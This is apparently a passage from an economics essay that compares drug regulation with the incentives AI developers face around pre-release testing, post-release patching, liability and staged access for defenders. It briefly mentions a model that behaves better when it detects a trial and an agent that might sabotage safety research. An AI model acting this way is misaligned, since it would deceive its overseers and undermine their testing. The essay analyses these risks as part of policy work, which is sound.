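A drug's patent ends on a known date, and copies usually follow. An AI model loses revenue mostly to better models, and a patent on the old model would not keep those off the market.

Regulatory exclusivity would be even harder to transfer to AI, because it depends on the FDA's control over sales. A generic drug maker needs the original trial results to get approval, but an AI developer doesn't need a rival's safety tests to release its own model. A government couldn't reward AI testing with this kind of exclusivity unless it first required models to be approved before release.

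A direct ban on copying wouldn't help much either. A version whose revenue halves every 12 weeks earns about 95 percent of its lifetime revenue in its first year. Extending the ban from one year to five would protect at most the other 5 percent, or 13 to 22 percent under the earlier assumptions about market growth. For a drug with steady sales, a five-year ban would protect five times as much revenue as a one-year ban. Protection against better models would be worth more to a developer, but the public would have to wait longer for those models.

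Because the window for an AI model closes mainly through obsolescence rather than patent expiry, the drug evidence overstates what longer legal exclusivity could do for AI testing. It may also overstate how far a short window pushes developers away from what society would want, since obsolescence gives society a reason to hurry too, and patent expiry does not.

A drug company can plan its trials around the date its patent expires, but an AI developer doesn't know when a better model will arrive. If it overestimates the risk of being beaten by a competitor, as the structural biologists did, it could rush its testing unnecessarily.

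### Repairs after release

A software company can fix a program that millions of people are already using, which a drug company can't do with a pill that a patient has swallowed. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a company that decides when to release its software and how much to invest in fixing it afterward. Waiting lets the company remove more bugs before release but delays its entry into the market. The two decisions reinforce each other, because a company that invests more in patching has less to lose by releasing early.

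Their argument depends on a patch costing almost the same for a thousand customers as for a million. Suppose a flaw takes three weeks to fix. In a small market, delaying the launch would cost the company $1 million a week in lost sales, or $3 million in total. Launching first would cost $200,000 a week until the repair was ready, plus an extra $5 million for the repair, or $5.6 million in total. In a market ten times as large, the lost sales and the weekly cost of the flaw are ten times as high, but the patch still costs $5 million. Delaying would then cost $30 million and launching first $11 million. A maker of physical goods would have to repair ten times as many items, for $50 million, so delaying would still cost it less.

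| | Fix before launch | Fix software after launch | Fix a physical product after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small market | $3 million | $5.6 million | $5.6 million |
| Market ten times as large | $30 million | $11 million | $56 million |

In the larger market, the software company launches first and fixes the flaw later, while the maker of physical goods still fixes it before launch. The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* similarly finds that market size affects the quality of software but not of physical goods. The largest AI developers have hundreds of millions of users, so they should have a strong incentive to launch first and fix flaws later.

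A software monopolist in this model nonetheless releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because, as in the earlier game of release dates, customers gain more than the developer can charge them. The model also leaves out harm to people who aren't customers.

When Arora and colleagues add a second company to their model, the company with the more valuable product releases it earlier than a monopolist would. The product has more bugs at first, but the company spends more on patching it. If AI works the same way, the best models could also be the ones released with the most problems still to fix.

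Competition also matters after release. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied flaws shared by several companies' software. They found that the time a company took to issue a patch depended on both the rivals and the companies in other markets that had the same flaw.

#### Models that run on the developer's computers

Most leading AI models run on computers that the developer controls, so the developer pays more of the cost when something goes wrong. *Patching the Cloud*, a 2015 extension of the earlier research, concludes that a company that hosts its own software still releases it earlier and with more defects than a company whose customers run their own copies. The hosting company also fixes a smaller share of those defects and makes more profit.

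Developers can adjust a hosted AI model's safeguards for every user at once. Drug companies have no comparable way to repair a product, so the drug evidence understates the temptation for AI developers to release a model before fixing faults that they can find and fix quickly. A developer could reasonably leave some minor faults until after launch.

#### Harm that a patch can't undo

This reasoning fails for open-weight models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes a one-time cost of releasing open weights because nobody can recall the copies. A developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it. A drug is easier to take back. Under the law reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), the government can withdraw a drug's approval if new information shows that its label is misleading and the company doesn't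 correct it.

A patch also can't undo harm that has already happened. If a user gets instructions for a weapon on the first day, fixing the safeguards on the second doesn't take the instructions away. The developer has to notice a fault before patching it. Customers usually report bad code, but someone who has found a way past the safeguards has good reason to keep quiet. And some faults are in what the model learned, so fixing them could require retraining and another round of tests.

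The ability to patch is therefore a poor reason to skip tests for catastrophic misuse. Developers might still treat it as a reason if they don't expect to pay for the harm.

#### Conditional approval of drugs

Drug regulators also sometimes allow a product to be sold before its testing is complete. The U.S. Code provides for expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions. Accelerated approval, described earlier, lets a company finish a follow-up trial after sales begin.

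Once a drug is on sale, its maker has a reason to finish the follow-up trial slowly. Suppose the drug earns $10 million a week and has a 50 percent chance of losing its approval when the results arrive. Each week of delay is then worth an average of $5 million to the company. Before approval, the company wants the results as soon as possible because it can't sell the drug without them.

An AI developer that finishes testing after release has the same incentive and less to lose from late results. By the end of a 12-week follow-up test, a typical frontier version would have earned half its lifetime revenue in a market without growth. A drug with 12 years of protection would have earned only about a quarter of its revenue by the end of a three-year trial. Withdrawing the AI model would therefore forfeit a smaller share of its lifetime revenue, so the threat of withdrawal would do less to encourage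 careful testing before launch.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a version of conditional approval that limits how many people an untested system can harm. A regulator decides whether the developer can release the system immediately or must try it out in a restricted setting. If the regulator requires a trial, it uses the results to decide whether the developer can release the system to the public or must withdraw it. This keeps the main advantage of accelerated approval, learning from real use, without exposing every customer during the trial. But a small trial can miss rare disasters, and a model that can detect that it is in a trial may behave better there than elsewhere.

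### Tests that help sell the product

Drug trials have to show that a drug works, and the company also uses the results to persuade doctors to prescribe it and insurers to pay for it. A company that runs a poor trial could fail to win approval or end up with a drug that few people want. Part of what a company spends on testing is therefore an investment in sales.

Some AI tests have the same value. Businesses want to know whether a coding agent follows instructions, reports its work honestly and resists hidden commands from attackers. Tests of hacking ability can also advertise a model, because defenders pay for the same skills that attackers want. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that before Mythos Preview's public release, Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

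Few customers will pay more because a model refuses to help with biological weapons, and a test that finds a dangerous ability can lead to safeguards that block some harmless requests. Customers have more reason to value tests for hidden misalignment, because they don't want an agent that deceives them, but they may not care whether it might sabotage the developer's own safety research.

Testing costs a developer much less if the results win customers. If two weeks of tests cost $20 million in delayed sales but bring in customers worth $15 million, the net cost is $5 million, compared with $20 million if customers ignore the results. On this point the drug evidence understates the pressure to shorten testing, most of all for tests of catastrophic risk. A developer in a hurry could cut those tests and keep the ones its customers ask about, so its published results might look as thorough as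 before.

Customers also have little reason to reward a result that they can't trust. Doctors know from FDA approval that an outside agency has checked the evidence, whereas AI developers mostly report on their own models. A government test could give AI customers the same assurance, but they can't judge what it means for a model to meet the standard unless they can see it. The White House hadn't released its testing framework to the public by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

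### Harm to people who aren't customers

A dangerous drug mostly hurts the people who take it. Their doctors can stop prescribing it, and they can sue. An AI model can help a criminal hurt people who have never used it, and the criminal who pays for the model may be satisfied with it.

Commey describes the problem with a simple formula. A private developer chooses the release policy that maximizes

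profit − χ × harm

where χ is the share of the harm that the developer takes into account. If χ is 1, it counts all the harm, and if χ is 0, it counts none.

The earlier testing example shows how much χ can matter, if the $20 million a week that testing initially saves is harm to the public and waiting still costs the developer $10 million a week:

| Share of the harm that the developer counts | How long it tests |
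|---|---|
| 100% | 4 weeks |
| 75% | 16 days |
| 50% or less | Not at all |

The developer stops testing entirely even when it counts half the harm its product causes. If drug companies count a larger share because most of the people they harm are customers, the drug evidence understates the pressure to shorten AI testing.

#### Liability for developers

Making developers pay for the harm they cause would raise χ. Software companies usually sell their products "as is" and disclaim liability in their contracts, according to the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Outsiders aren't bound by those contracts, but they may still struggle to win a negligence case, because it is hard to say what level of care the law should expect from a software developer.

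In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Weil argues for strict liability. Someone who keeps a tiger or blasts with dynamite must pay for any injuries, even after taking reasonable precautions, because the activity is unusually dangerous. Weil sees frontier AI development in much the same way. Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for harm even if it had tested as much as everyone else, so it would gain from any further test that prevented enough harm.

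Liability has two main weaknesses here. First, a company can't pay more than it has, so a developer worth $500 billion that caused a $5 trillion disaster would escape 90 percent of the bill. Second, developers disagree about the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues show that taxes on expected harm don't lead to the best outcome when people hold different beliefs about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers expect. Liability could fail similarly, because a developer that is wrongly confident that its model is safe expects to pay little and sees no need for another week of tests.

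#### A head start for defenders

Staged access can reduce harm to outsiders even if the developer finds no more faults in the model. The developer first gives the model to people who will use it for defense, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and releases it more widely later.

Landolt and colleagues model this as a race over software flaws. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write code that exploits it, or work backward from a patch the defender has already shipped. A more capable AI model raises each side's chance of completing a step in a given week.

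For a single flaw, their estimates imply the following average times, leaving out attacks that start from a patch:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a patch | Attacker is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use Opus 4.6) | 13 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Both sides | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Defenders only | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |

Giving the stronger model to both sides at once helps the attacker more, because the defender has more steps to complete and then has to wait for users to install the patch. Giving it to defenders first lets them ship the patch before the attacker is ready.

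The developer in this model chooses the length of the head start by weighing the benefit to defenders against the cost of delaying the public release. As the weekly cost of delay rises, the best head start becomes shorter. For Mythos Preview, the best length is 24 weeks if there are two flaws to fix, which reduces attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per week. If there is only one flaw, the best length is about 12 weeks. Anthropic publicly released an AI model of the same class after about nine weeks, but with safeguards, which the calculation leaves out.

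Neither figure reliably shows how long Anthropic should have waited, because the chances of completing each step come from five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, and the harm from delay is an assumption. The more robust finding is that some head start was best in 80 to 95 percent of the simulations for each new model.

Commercial pressure can also make the head start too short. Suppose a developer loses $10 million for each week it delays the public release, but $6 million of that goes to rivals whose models serve customers almost as well. The delay then costs society much less than it costs the developer. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a developer's choice may not be the best one for society, and they leave competition between developers for future work.

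Competition matters because an attacker may not have to wait for the public release. In Commey's model, a head start works only if defenders put their protection in place before the attacker gets a comparable model and before the developer releases its own. Suppose defenders take an average of 10 weeks:

| Average time for attackers to get a comparable model | 9-week head start works | 24-week head start works |
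|---|---|---|
| About 1 year | 55% | 80% |
| 4 months | 48% | 62% |

The one-year figure is Commey's starting assumption, and four months is close to the shortest recent lag of open-weight models. The faster rivals catch up, the less defenders gain when a developer waits longer. Restricting a model can even backfire if attackers find substitutes sooner than defenders without early access do. With Commey's starting values, 61 percent of sophisticated attackers would have a substitute after a year, compared with 50 percent of those defenders.

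#### Combining liability with a head start

Defenders also have to use their extra time well. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. A head start gives the bank time to make repairs, and making the bank, rather than the AI developer, liable for any breach gives it a reason to do so.

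More liability isn't always better, because an attacker who expects the bank to fix its flaws will hurry to strike first. Suppose an extra $5 million of repairs would prevent $6 million of expected harm if the attacker didn't react. If the attacker's haste cuts that benefit to $4 million, the repairs cost more than they save. A longer head start makes higher liability more useful, because the bank can finish more repairs before the attacker gets access. But if delaying wider access is costly, a shorter head start with only partial liability can be the better choice.

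Giving defenders access to a model before its wider release gives them time to fix flaws in other software, but it doesn't replace testing, because it can expose them to faults in the model that the developer hasn't found. Drug companies have no equivalent, since giving a medicine to some patients first doesn't protect others from it. An AI developer could use staged access to earn revenue from a few customers while it keeps testing, which would reduce the cost of a longer test. But it could also use the limited access to justify testing less before those first customers get the model.
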